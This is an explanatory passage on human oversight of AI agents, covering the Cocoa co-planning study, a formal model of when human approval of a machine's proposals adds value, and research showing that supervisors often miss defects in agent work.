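*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) is a system for scientific researchers that works inside a document. It lets people assign each step of a plan to themselves or to the agent, and the agent stops when it reaches one of the person's steps. People can also correct the result of any step, change the rest of the plan and run it again, so they can decide what to do next after seeing what the agent has found.

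Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent, using questions from their own projects.

| | Chat | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|
| Median rating for how easily they could steer it (1–5) | 3 | 4 |
| Median rating for ease of use (1–5) | 4.5 | 4 |
| Share of session spent reading results | 54% | 34% |
| Share of session spent correcting results or doing steps themselves | 3% | 15% |

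All of these differences are significant except the one in ease of use. Ratings of how useful the results were did not differ significantly. Feng and colleagues see the change in how people spent their time as a move from passive reading to active involvement. That's fair, but people also find mistakes by reading, and the study didn't measure whether they found more or fewer.

In the lab, most people gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly for lack of time. Seven of them then volunteered to use Cocoa for a week on their own research, and they kept more steps for themselves, such as strategic decisions, close reading and working out what was new about an idea. Seven people are too few to generalise from, but the change suggests that short experiments may underestimate how much people want to do themselves when the work is their own.

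### Whether the person can judge what they approve

All of these designs depend on how well the person judges what the agent proposes. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, build a mathematical model that separates the machine's proposal, the person's evaluation of it and the action that follows. The person carries out an accepted proposal if the machine is only advising, and the machine carries it out if it requested authorisation. In both cases, a person who refuses does what they think best instead.

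Their example is a choice between three bridges. A short-sighted person would take a safe bridge worth 16.6 points, and a robot acting alone would take one worth about 120. The robot can also advise the person to take a third bridge, which has a cost at first but is worth 132 points in the long run. If the person accepts this advice with probability ρ, the expected value is

132ρ + 16.6(1 − ρ)

Asking the person yields more than 120 points only if ρ, the probability that the person accepts, is at least 0.90. An attentive person who accepts 95 percent of the time gets about 126 points, and an inattentive one who accepts 20 percent of the time gets about 40. So asking a person who often turns down good proposals can be worse than letting the machine act.

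The threshold of 0.90 depends on whose interests count. Under the robot's scoring, its bridge is worth 120, including 20 points earned immediately for crossing. The person instead loses 15 points by crossing. Under the person's scoring, the robot's choice is worth about 85, and giving advice is the better arrangement if the person accepts it at least 59 percent of the time. The numbers are invented, and no people took part.

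The example also assumes that the proposal is good. If the agent has picked the wrong itinerary, a person who accepts 95 percent of proposals is unlikely to reject it. Approval is useful only if people accept good proposals more often than bad ones, and participants in the study by He and colleagues trusted good and bad plans almost equally.

People can fail to tell sound work from defective work even when they are trying. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who supervised agents on programming tasks. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although how often they found defects varied a lot. Someone checking a holiday booking could make the same mistake by confirming the dates, names and price but not opening the refund page.

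People may not learn about failures from their own experience either. In the survey in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who thought a failure was plausible but had never experienced it rated it as harder to notice than people who had experienced it. One likely reason is that people know only about the failures they noticed, so those who report none may include some who missed them.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports another difficulty, found in three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People's idea of a correct result is partly subjective and can change as they work. For example, the family might not care about refunds until they see how little extra a refundable option costs.

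*Babysitting AI Agents* recommends that people supervise the "mandate", their expectations of how the agent should do the task, and step in when those expectations need to change. For the holiday, the mandate might include "we may have to cancel". The agent could then choose the seats itself, but would have to check with the family if it found no refundable fare. It would also have to recognise that the fare matters to the mandate and the seats don't. If it got that wrong, it wouldn't ask the family about the fare.
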